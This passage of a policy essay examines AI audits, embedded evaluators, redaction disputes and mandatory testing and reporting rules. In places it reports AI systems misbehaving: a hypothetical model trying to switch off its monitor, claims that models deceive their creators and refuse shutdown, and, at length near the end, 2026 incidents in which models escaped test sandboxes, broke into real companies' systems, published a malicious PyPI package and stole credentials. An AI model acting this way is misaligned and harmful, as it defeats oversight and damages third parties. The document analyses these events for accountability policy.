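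With that caution, commenters agreed on several points, which NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) summarizes. The agency concludes that obligations should increase with a system's risk and capability. Commenters wanted extra duties fitted to each sector, because a hospital and a bank can do different kinds of damage. They argued for holding developers responsible for early decisions about a model, which the businesses that later build on it cannot undo. They also thought that evaluators should use common criteria and that too few people were able to do the work.

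The harder question was how much of the assessment a company could do itself. Commenters valued self-assessment because it finds risks, teaches staff to look for them and gives an outside evaluator material to start from. A company's engineers know the system best and can examine it months before anyone else, but they answer to managers who want to launch it. Heron's engineers would be good at finding out why the model complied with six dangerous requests, but a poor choice to decide whether the company broke its word about the missing tests.

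NTIA grouped internal and independent evaluations together and wanted the government to help with both. Companies and their critics did not always take opposite sides. In its June 2023 comment to NTIA, Anthropic asked the government to require outside red teaming of advanced systems before their release. It wanted auditors who understood the technology, could protect company secrets and would not slow American developers down too much. A developer might reasonably want such a rule, since a careful company pays for outside testing anyway and would prefer its competitors to pay for it too.

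Commenters said that being unable to see the components of an AI system was one of the chief barriers to accountability. Without the transcripts, for example, nobody outside the company would learn about Heron's attempts to switch off its monitor. NTIA concluded that "eligible evaluators" needed a way to get appropriate access while the risks were controlled.

A careless auditor could leak a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or reveal methods that competitors would like to copy. More than 90 percent of the organisations that commented raised privacy as a concern about AI in general, and Goodman warned that audits can themselves expose personal information if their designers are careless. For example, the transcripts that would show how Heron behaves in a hospital are full of details about patients' illnesses. Somebody therefore has to decide who counts as "eligible".

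NTIA made eight recommendations, several of them about audits. It said federal agencies should write guidelines for audits and auditors, including standards for certifying auditors. It also said the government should pay for test datasets, computing, training and support for outside evaluators, keep national registers of audits, high-risk AI systems and incidents, and require its suppliers to follow sound practices.

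NTIA's strongest recommendation was that agencies should "require as needed" independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk models and systems. NTIA meant systems whose use by an organisation could seriously harm people's rights or safety. Some would need an evaluation or certificate before release and further checks afterwards. Some agencies already had the legal power to require this, but others would need new legislation. The wording "as needed" left the hardest decisions to the agencies. Part of the plan also depended on NIST's tasks under the Biden order that President Trump later revoked.

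### Audits for national security

In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group separate from CAIDP, proposed a different kind of audit. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) urges the new administration to introduce "third-party national security audits for advanced AI" and calls them the group's number one priority. The group argued that advanced models deceive their creators, refuse orders to shut down and are increasingly able to coach terrorists in cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. It feared that with such models in charge of weapons, power grids and communications, even a moderate failure could cut off critical infrastructure.

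Most of the audits that NTIA discussed would give customers and the public a reason to trust a system. These audits, by contrast, would mainly help security agencies understand the threats and verify that leading American technology is secure. An auditor working for them would care more about whether a foreign spy could steal Heron than about whether it treats job applicants fairly. The findings would probably be secret, so the public would have to trust the agencies to act on them.

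The group does not say in its executive summary that the audits would be mandatory. They would be much weaker if developers could decline, because an agency trying to understand the threats most needs to hear about the companies that don't want an auditor. The group also does not say there who would choose and pay the auditors. Its other recommendations would help the government respond to a crisis. The group wanted the government to collect data on cyber incidents by treating frontier AI as essential infrastructure, and to insist that developers take part in emergency planning.

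### When the developer chooses and pays

An auditor can go easy on a client without being dishonest. Suppose the firm that audited Heron expects a 90 percent chance of being hired again after a clean report and a 40 percent chance after a critical one. If the fee is $500,000, a critical report costs the firm an expected $250,000 of next year's income. Other developers may also hear that the firm is difficult. Its staff can respond to this pressure by accepting the company's view that two of the updates were minor.

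Strong evidence about this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires audits of polluting plants and where the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

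Under the old rules, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The repeated measurements may have been essential, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee has little reason to be thorough if nobody checks the work.

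In other industries, companies mostly still choose and pay the firms that examine them. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to register and inspect the auditors of public companies. A committee of the company's directors, instead of its managers, now chooses and pays the auditor. Credit ratings had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some ratings, but the final law required a study first, and regulators never adopted the idea. Licensing auditors seems to be easier to agree on than taking away a client's choice of them.

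In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health. They found that the systems vary widely in design, and they doubted that audits alone would hold AI companies to account. They concluded that accountability depends on the arrangement around the audit, including who may take part and what access they get. The experiment in Gujarat supports this conclusion, because changing the rules for hiring and paying auditors changed the readings even though the plants and the limits stayed the same.

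### A clearinghouse for auditors

Garcia and Siegel Singh propose applying something close to the Gujarat rules to AI in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They object that safety claims about AI still depend on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. Their clearinghouse would be a federal body that oversees audit firms, accredits those that meet minimum standards, helps finance new ones, and decides which firm carries out each audit.

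Suppose Heron's developer joined. It would pay a fee to the clearinghouse, which would assign the audit to an accredited firm with no ties to the company. If the firm wrote a critical report, the developer could not switch to a friendlier firm the following year. The firm could still lose its accreditation for poor work, so its income would depend more on the clearinghouse's opinion than on the client's.

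The plan's most obvious weakness is that the fees would be "opt-in". A developer with something to hide would stay out, as it can with the government's voluntary tests. The clearinghouse would need something else to draw developers in, such as insurers or federal buyers insisting on its audits. Neutral assignment also requires a choice of auditors, but few organisations can now examine a frontier model, and several of them have worked with the same companies for years. The money for new firms therefore matters as much as the rules on assignment.

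Garcia and Siegel Singh would rather have the government oversee private auditors than have an agency do the audits, partly because of two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies when a statute is unclear, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The Federation of American Scientists paper predicts that neutral technical oversight by agencies will suffer as a result. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so an administration that wanted to protect or punish a particular company could pressure the people who assign the auditors.

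University researchers and journalists can be useful examiners, but they often test public models without asking permission, and a company's terms of use may forbid their tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and not to close their accounts for breaking the usual rules. Without the second promise, a researcher who discovered that Heron explains how to make a nerve agent might lose access before finishing the study.

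Such protection would suit auditors who want to look for discrimination or check advertised claims, but it would not give them access to files. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, has examined models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, without the companies' help because anyone can download the models. It needs an invitation to examine American developers' unreleased models.

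### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, for instance if the model interferes with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings, which evaluators cannot learn by questioning the model. A finished model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. According to Apollo, testing the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

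In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and asked other companies to do the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. The White House accord of that month also contains a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

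In that announcement, on 15 October, Anthropic opened its offices to METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and company equipment, and can use Anthropic's internal tools to see roughly what its own risk assessors see. Anthropic also works with the consulting company Accenture and with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which in its view rules out anyone who owns shares in the company they evaluate.

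OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors, each with a separate task. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior.

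Apollo's team will check whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, and whether it has happened during internal use. They will also ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

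Goodfire's job looks less like an audit. Its researchers will study what happens inside models during training and write mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although they will publish some findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work. It also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire would be a strange choice to judge OpenAI because it could still become part of the company, but it may be very useful for finding faults.

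The terms differ between companies, and even between assessors at the same company:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, meant to be ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
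| Publication | Findings, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for set categories of information and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

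Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request to see more. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

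Transluce will examine at least one model that is for internal use only, and it cannot publish results about any such model. The board's committee will have information on these systems, which Apollo considers among the most dangerous, but the public will not. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some influence over whether Apollo can publish what staff say when their managers are not in the room, which is often the most useful evidence for an auditor. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

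NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

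This is a large advance for a few organisations over what commenters described to NTIA in 2023. METR's staff can now see things that no outside evaluator could have demanded then. But NTIA wanted government support for widespread scrutiny, and a civil rights group that suspects Heron of steering home buyers by race has no more access to the files than before. The companies decide who is eligible, and so far they have mostly chosen specialists in the dangers of very capable models.

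### How independent is an embedded assessor?

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free model use. Transluce is also working at OpenAI without a fee, while OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. Working without a fee removes the $250,000 problem, but an evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing unreleased models still has good reason not to annoy the company that shows them.

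In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and doubts that METR could meet the accountants' standard.

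Part of this criticism is hard to answer because the field is small. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to examine them have friends who build them, so strict rules against such ties would disqualify some of the best evaluators. Disclosure and cooling-off periods between jobs are a milder remedy, and OpenAI's protocols include both. These measures would be more convincing if an outside body, such as an accreditor, enforced them.

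Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The two are similar mainly in that both work inside the company they examine. METR cannot insist on staying or order the company to change its practices, whereas a bank cannot refuse or remove its examiners and must follow its regulator's orders. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential. An embedded evaluator therefore relies on public embarrassment rather than legal orders, which makes the rules on redaction especially important.

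Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law could give METR a right to access instead of an invitation from Anthropic, and could have someone other than Anthropic choose the evaluators.

### A report with most of its evidence missing

The first big test of Anthropic's redaction rules came three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI in the research.

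METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the removal and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts therefore can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

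METR had an easier time earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment dealt with a more sensitive subject, the speed of a company's research, which competitors badly want to know. Redaction is therefore likely to be heaviest where an audit concerns a company's commercial advantage, even if the public has a strong interest in the findings.

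The assessment did uncover a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that readers would otherwise have missed. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, like the claim that Heron refuses 97 percent of dangerous requests, but only someone with access to both versions could see what it left out.

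A British parliamentary committee has since asked for the unredacted report, in a letter that its chair, Liam Byrne, sent to Anthropic on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December, saying that the material was highly commercially sensitive. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company keeps under review. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

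Byrne's suggestion resembles OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, whose full findings go to a board committee. The important difference is that Parliament is outside the company. A second reader who sees everything could at least confirm that the redactions hide trade secrets and not embarrassing facts. In the United States, the federal testing center could do this, since its staff already handle companies' confidential models.

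### Auditing without settled rules

Even a perfectly independent auditor needs criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure again. Nobody can measure a model's intentions this way, so assigning auditors at random might only make the selection of opinions fairer.

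An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that the organisation never meant to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. At a conference in October, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators need suitable expertise as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make their results difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes. Evaluators who test only the model may also miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

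Cotra's objection applies most strongly to judgements about whether a model is safe. An auditor can already use the files to check whether Heron's developer repeated a test when it said it would, whether its monitoring covers all internal use, or whether its public figures match its private ones. A company can make these checks easier by writing "before every update" in its policy instead of "before every major update".

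For the harder judgements, publishing the argument may be more useful than publishing a verdict. METR (2026) did this in May with its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published its original review, an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, and an appendix on the differences between the two. Readers could see what METR had criticised and how Anthropic responded, and decide whether the response was good enough.

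## Should testing and audits be compulsory?

METR and the federal testing center can examine an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Democrats, who take control of both chambers of Congress in January, are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

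A mandate could require developers to test their models, admit an outside auditor, report what they already know, or get permission before releasing a model. A company can file a report in a few weeks, but a permission system needs a test that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones. A good objection to requiring permission may therefore be a weak argument against mandatory reporting.

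### The reporting rule of 2024

The federal government has already tried compulsory reporting. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required companies that seemed to be developing the largest models to answer a survey. In September it proposed requiring such reports regularly. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would make companies and individuals in the United States report plans to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or to acquire a cluster of linked chips capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that speed, running at full speed throughout, would take 11.6 days to carry out 10^26 operations.

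Notices were due four times a year and covered plans for the next six months. If Heron's developer decided in March to start such a training run in August, it would have to email the bureau by 15 April. The bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the training plans, the possession and security of the model's weights, and the results of any red teaming, including what the company had done to improve them. The bureau particularly wanted to know whether a model could help amateurs obtain biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself. Companies that failed to report could face criminal prosecution, according to Mondaq.

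But the proposal did not require anyone to run tests, so a developer that ran none would have no results to report. It also gave the bureau no power to delay a launch over a worrying answer.

The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. It reasoned that military suppliers would increasingly build large models into their products, so the government needed to know how reliable and secure the models were.

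Three trade associations objected to the details more than to the principle. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, in CCIA (2024), wanted companies to report once or twice a year and have 60 days to answer questions. The Software & Information Industry Association, in SIIA (2024), also asked for less frequent reports and wanted questions limited to national security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) recommended annual reports. All three asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster that had not changed. The bureau's explanation of the rule allowed a simple notice in that case, but the text of the rule was less clear.

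The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposal and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. That advice looks good in hindsight, because President Trump could not have ended a requirement set by statute with an executive order. The rule was still not final when he revoked the Biden order behind it. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the bureau was no longer under orders to use it to require the reports.

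### Why consent may not be enough

Under a voluntary scheme, a developer has the most reason to withdraw when it expects a test to find an expensive problem, which is also when the public has the most reason to want the test.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) favors "voluntary technical evaluations" for major risks. Developers' conduct so far partly supports this position. By May 2026 five leading developers had agreed to let the federal center test their models, and two have since let outside assessors into their offices. But this cooperation has mostly involved findings the companies could accept. Anthropic was much less open when METR studied the speed of the company's research.

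Competition can also discourage testing, even among companies that want it. Suppose that Heron's developer and a rival are both preparing a launch, and that thorough tests cost $10 million and take a month. If only one company tests, it loses $30 million in sales to the other. An accident with either model would damage trust in both, so one company's tests save each of them $15 million in expected losses. The table shows how much Heron's developer would gain or lose, compared with a situation in which neither company tests:

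| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer tests | Gains $20 million | Loses $25 million |
| Heron's developer skips the tests | Gains $45 million | No change |

Heron's developer earns more by skipping the tests whether or not its rival tests, and the same is true of the rival. If both follow their own interests, neither tests, although each would be $20 million better off if both did. A law requiring both to test would solve the problem. This gives a company a reason to ask for compulsory red teaming, as Anthropic did in its 2023 request to NTIA.

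The result depends on the invented figures. If customers would pay the tested company at least $25 million more, testing would be worthwhile without a law. In reality, competition has not eliminated testing, since the leading developers all test their models, but it may partly explain why outside evaluators have had so little time.

When a model fails, the harm may fall on people who neither developed nor bought it. If Heron steers home buyers away from certain neighbourhoods because of their race, the estate agency that chose Heron may never notice. The National Fair Housing Alliance had such uses in mind when it asked NIST for stricter standards. In a broader request to OSTP, CDT (2025) called for federal agencies to use both "regulatory and non-regulatory approaches" to protect people's rights when companies develop and use AI. Opponents can answer that injured people may sue under existing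 law, but a family that sees only the houses Heron recommends has no reason to suspect discrimination.

Buyers have trouble too. According to Just Security, CDT warned OSTP that a government in a hurry to adopt AI could waste money on "snake oil" products. A large agency can write an audit into its contract, which a small clinic can't do. Suppose that 400 clinics would each gain $5,000 from a reliable audit of Heron. The total gain would be $2 million, four times the audit's $500,000 cost, but no single clinic would pay for it. The developer would probably pay for the audit and advertise the result if it expected a good one, so a mandate would matter most for developers that expected a bad one.

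### Can the tests carry legal force?

SIIA warned the bureau about "the early state of the science" of testing for dangerous capabilities. It said the popular benchmarks are imperfect, that companies can game them, and that they will probably change. If a law named one, developers might have to keep running it after researchers had stopped trusting it.

A legal pass mark makes the problem worse. A law might forbid the release of any model that complies with more than 4 percent of dangerous requests on a test of 200, which allows eight failures. A model that complies with 3 percent of such requests in the long run would exceed that limit by chance about 15 percent of the time. A model that complies with 6 percent would pass about 15 percent of the time. If its developer could run the test three times, with new requests each time, and submit the best result, the chance of passing would rise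 to about 38 percent.

Lawmakers could require tests to include more requests and forbid repeated attempts, but the result would still cover only the kinds of request the examiners had thought of. A pass could also do harm if it made customers less careful or helped the developer in court. SIIA told the bureau that outside evaluators are valuable but "not typically in a position to make general determinations" about whether a model is fit for release. Commenters who want companies to wait for an evaluator's approval have to explain how the evaluator could make that determination.

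The objection is much weaker against a duty to report, because reporting does not require a pass mark. A developer can state which tests it ran, how it ran them and how uncertain the results are. SIIA itself asked for more open-ended questions so that companies could explain their safeguards. Regulators might also learn sooner which tests are useless if they could compare several developers' results.

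### What compliance would cost

The bureau estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. It expected the rule to cover up to 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. CCIA said that this "vastly underestimates" the work. The Chamber surveyed its members and reached a similar conclusion, because a report would need work from engineers, red teams, lawyers and the people who forecast demand for computing.

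None of the three trade associations gave its own estimate. No company had yet complied with the rule, but those that answered the January survey presumably knew roughly how long answering it had taken. The agency that wanted the reports forecast 5,000 hours, and the businesses that would have to write them objected, but neither the forecast nor the objections are measurements of the actual burden.

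Even if the bureau's estimate was too low by a factor of ten, a company's annual reporting cost would be only about half a percent of the cost of a training run that just reached the threshold, by a rough calculation. At an assumed $200 an hour, 333 hours cost about $67,000, so ten times as many would cost each company about $670,000 a year. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the training run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost almost $140 million.

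Testing and waiting could cost much more than reporting. If a new model replaces Heron ten months after Heron's planned launch date, a month's delay would lose up to a tenth of Heron's sales. Google told OSTP that America's lead in AI "is not assured" and that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models. The most persuasive version of this argument is that an American company would wait for its test while a foreign competitor released a model that anyone could download. Congress could apply the same rule to every model sold in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading a foreign one.

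The size of this disadvantage is unclear, because Google and the three trade associations did not estimate how many weeks complying with a mandate would take or how much business would move abroad. Their argument is also weaker against a rule like the one proposed in 2024, which would have required companies to report but not to wait.

### Small companies and open models

Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. A $500,000 audit would take 0.05 percent of revenue from a developer with $1 billion in sales, and 10 percent from one with $5 million. SIIA feared that quarterly reports would burden start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) later described the cost of complying with AI laws as "a tax on Main Street businesses", which have to spend limited money on lawyers.

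The 2024 proposal would have avoided most of this problem. The bureau described every company above its thresholds as "well-resourced", since small businesses usually can't afford so much computing. A rule that covered everyone who uses AI in hiring or health care would apply to small businesses too. They might also pay indirectly if developers raised their prices. *3C’s Response* (2025), from the Connected Commerce Council, a nonprofit that speaks for small businesses, asked OSTP to protect their access to AI tools. The council's members are more likely to be Heron's customers than its competitors. A mandate would hurt them if it made Heron more expensive, but help them if it kept an unreliable version off the market.

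Open models raise a separate difficulty. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, argued that questions about the "ownership and possession" of a model's weights make little sense when informal contributors in several countries have worked on the model. Volunteers might leave a project if taking part came with federal paperwork. CDT also opposed restrictions on open models, saying they would lose the benefits of openness without improving public safety.

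These are good reasons to exempt volunteers, but not necessarily the company that trains the original model. A training run of 10^26 operations requires a great deal of money and a contract for chips, and a company with both can file a report. Most people who later adapt the model would use far less computing power and stay below the threshold. A duty to control the model after release would be a much heavier burden on open developers, because they cannot recall copies or see how people use them.

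### Trade secrets and safeguards

Google urged the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or let competitors copy a product. It also said that a detailed report on how testers got past Heron's safeguards could give attackers a "roadmap". Google accepted that developers should publish technical reports and model cards (short descriptions of a model and its tests), and called this an industry norm.

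A company might fight a requirement to disclose even fairly general information. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, describes xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data. The law's supporters think the information would help the public identify risks, while xAI treats it as a trade secret.

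Lawmakers can avoid much of this conflict by having companies report to the government in confidence. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing the kind of information in the 2024 reports unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The trade associations still wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Their complaint about security was stronger, because the bureau planned to collect some of the AI industry's most sensitive information by email. SIIA pointed out that someone who broke into an inbox might find both an encrypted file and the separate message with its password. It suggested a secure portal like one the federal cybersecurity agency already used.

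A portal would not remove all the risk, because a single database with the secrets of 15 developers would attract spies. Confidential reporting also leaves customers and outside researchers with nothing to check. Google's objection is therefore a strong argument against publishing attack methods but a weak one against publishing basic facts, such as whether a company ran a test.

### Existing laws and the division of responsibility

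Business Roundtable, whose members run more than 200 large companies, asked the administration in March 2025 to look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules. It noted that federal statutes on particular industries and subjects already cover many uses of AI. It said any new rule should be narrow and deal with "evidence-based, real-world threats rather than conjectural harm". It also wanted reporting requirements that avoid "unnecessary information collection" and do not slow innovation.

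This approach works well when the harm comes from a particular use. A bank that uses Heron to assess loans must already obey laws against discrimination in lending, and a banking regulator knows more about loans than an AI agency would. Google also wanted to build on existing rules, and observed that autocorrect does not pose the same risks as an AI system in an emergency room. A single testing law for both would be too strict for autocorrect or too lax for the emergency room system.

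But a model's general abilities are not specific to any industry, so no banking or hospital regulator is responsible for finding out before release whether Heron can break into networks. Google partly accepted this point, since it wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models for cybersecurity and national security dangers. Business Roundtable's demand for evidence is also harder to meet for a rare disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, than for a common mistake.

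Google also wanted the party with the most control over a step to bear the responsibility, and any liability, for that step. Under this approach, if a hospital buys Heron to summarise records and then tells doctors to stop checking the summaries, the hospital would be responsible for that decision. Google added that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or users, but should give the businesses that deploy a model the documentation they need to follow the law.

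Much of this is reasonable, and it supports the case for compulsory disclosure. It is fair to hold a hospital responsible for its use of Heron only if the hospital knows how often Heron leaves out an allergy. The developer may have tested this, but the hospital can't make it share the results unless a contract or law requires it.

The theory is less convincing for extreme misuse. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* objected that under Google's approach, the company would not be responsible if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen. That person would deserve most of the blame, but if they used the developer's own chatbot, no other business was providing the model, and only the developer could have tested and strengthened the safeguards.

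### The break-ins of 2026

Events in 2026 tested several of these arguments. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

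The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which a player breaks into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, was misconfigured. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's public products.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 stole its credentials and used them to gain further access. In the third, an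 internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

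Supporters of a mandate can point out that the victims had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so they could hardly have sued. They learned about the intrusions because a competitor's announcement prompted Anthropic to look, and because Anthropic chose to tell them, which a less open company might not have done.

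Anthropic's first account was also too favourable. In July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. In September, after more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also described a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. METR is investigating all four, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

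Opponents of compulsory testing also have good evidence, because the tests caused the harm. An outside evaluation company had built the environment behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a government institute also had an incident. Requiring many more tests of this kind without rules on containing them might cause more break-ins. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A regulator relying on those audits would have been wrongly reassured. The companies also disclosed the incidents without a federal mandate to report them.

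The 2024 rule would probably not have revealed the January break-in quickly either. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August, so a notice in April or July could not have described it. A duty to report is of little use if a company doesn't know what its models have done, so companies should also have to keep records and examine them.

The break-ins therefore support compulsory incident reports and minimum security for test environments more clearly than they support a compulsory pass before release. They also show how accidents can lead to better tests. After the PyPI case, Anthropic built a simulated version of it, a test nobody had before. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about what these figures mean for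 real systems.

### Between voluntary and compulsory

Many proposals would require testing and audits only for the largest or most capable models. A June 2026 draft bill took this approach, covering developers of frontier models but not most businesses that use them, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). A threshold spares small companies, but lawmakers have to decide which measure to base it on.

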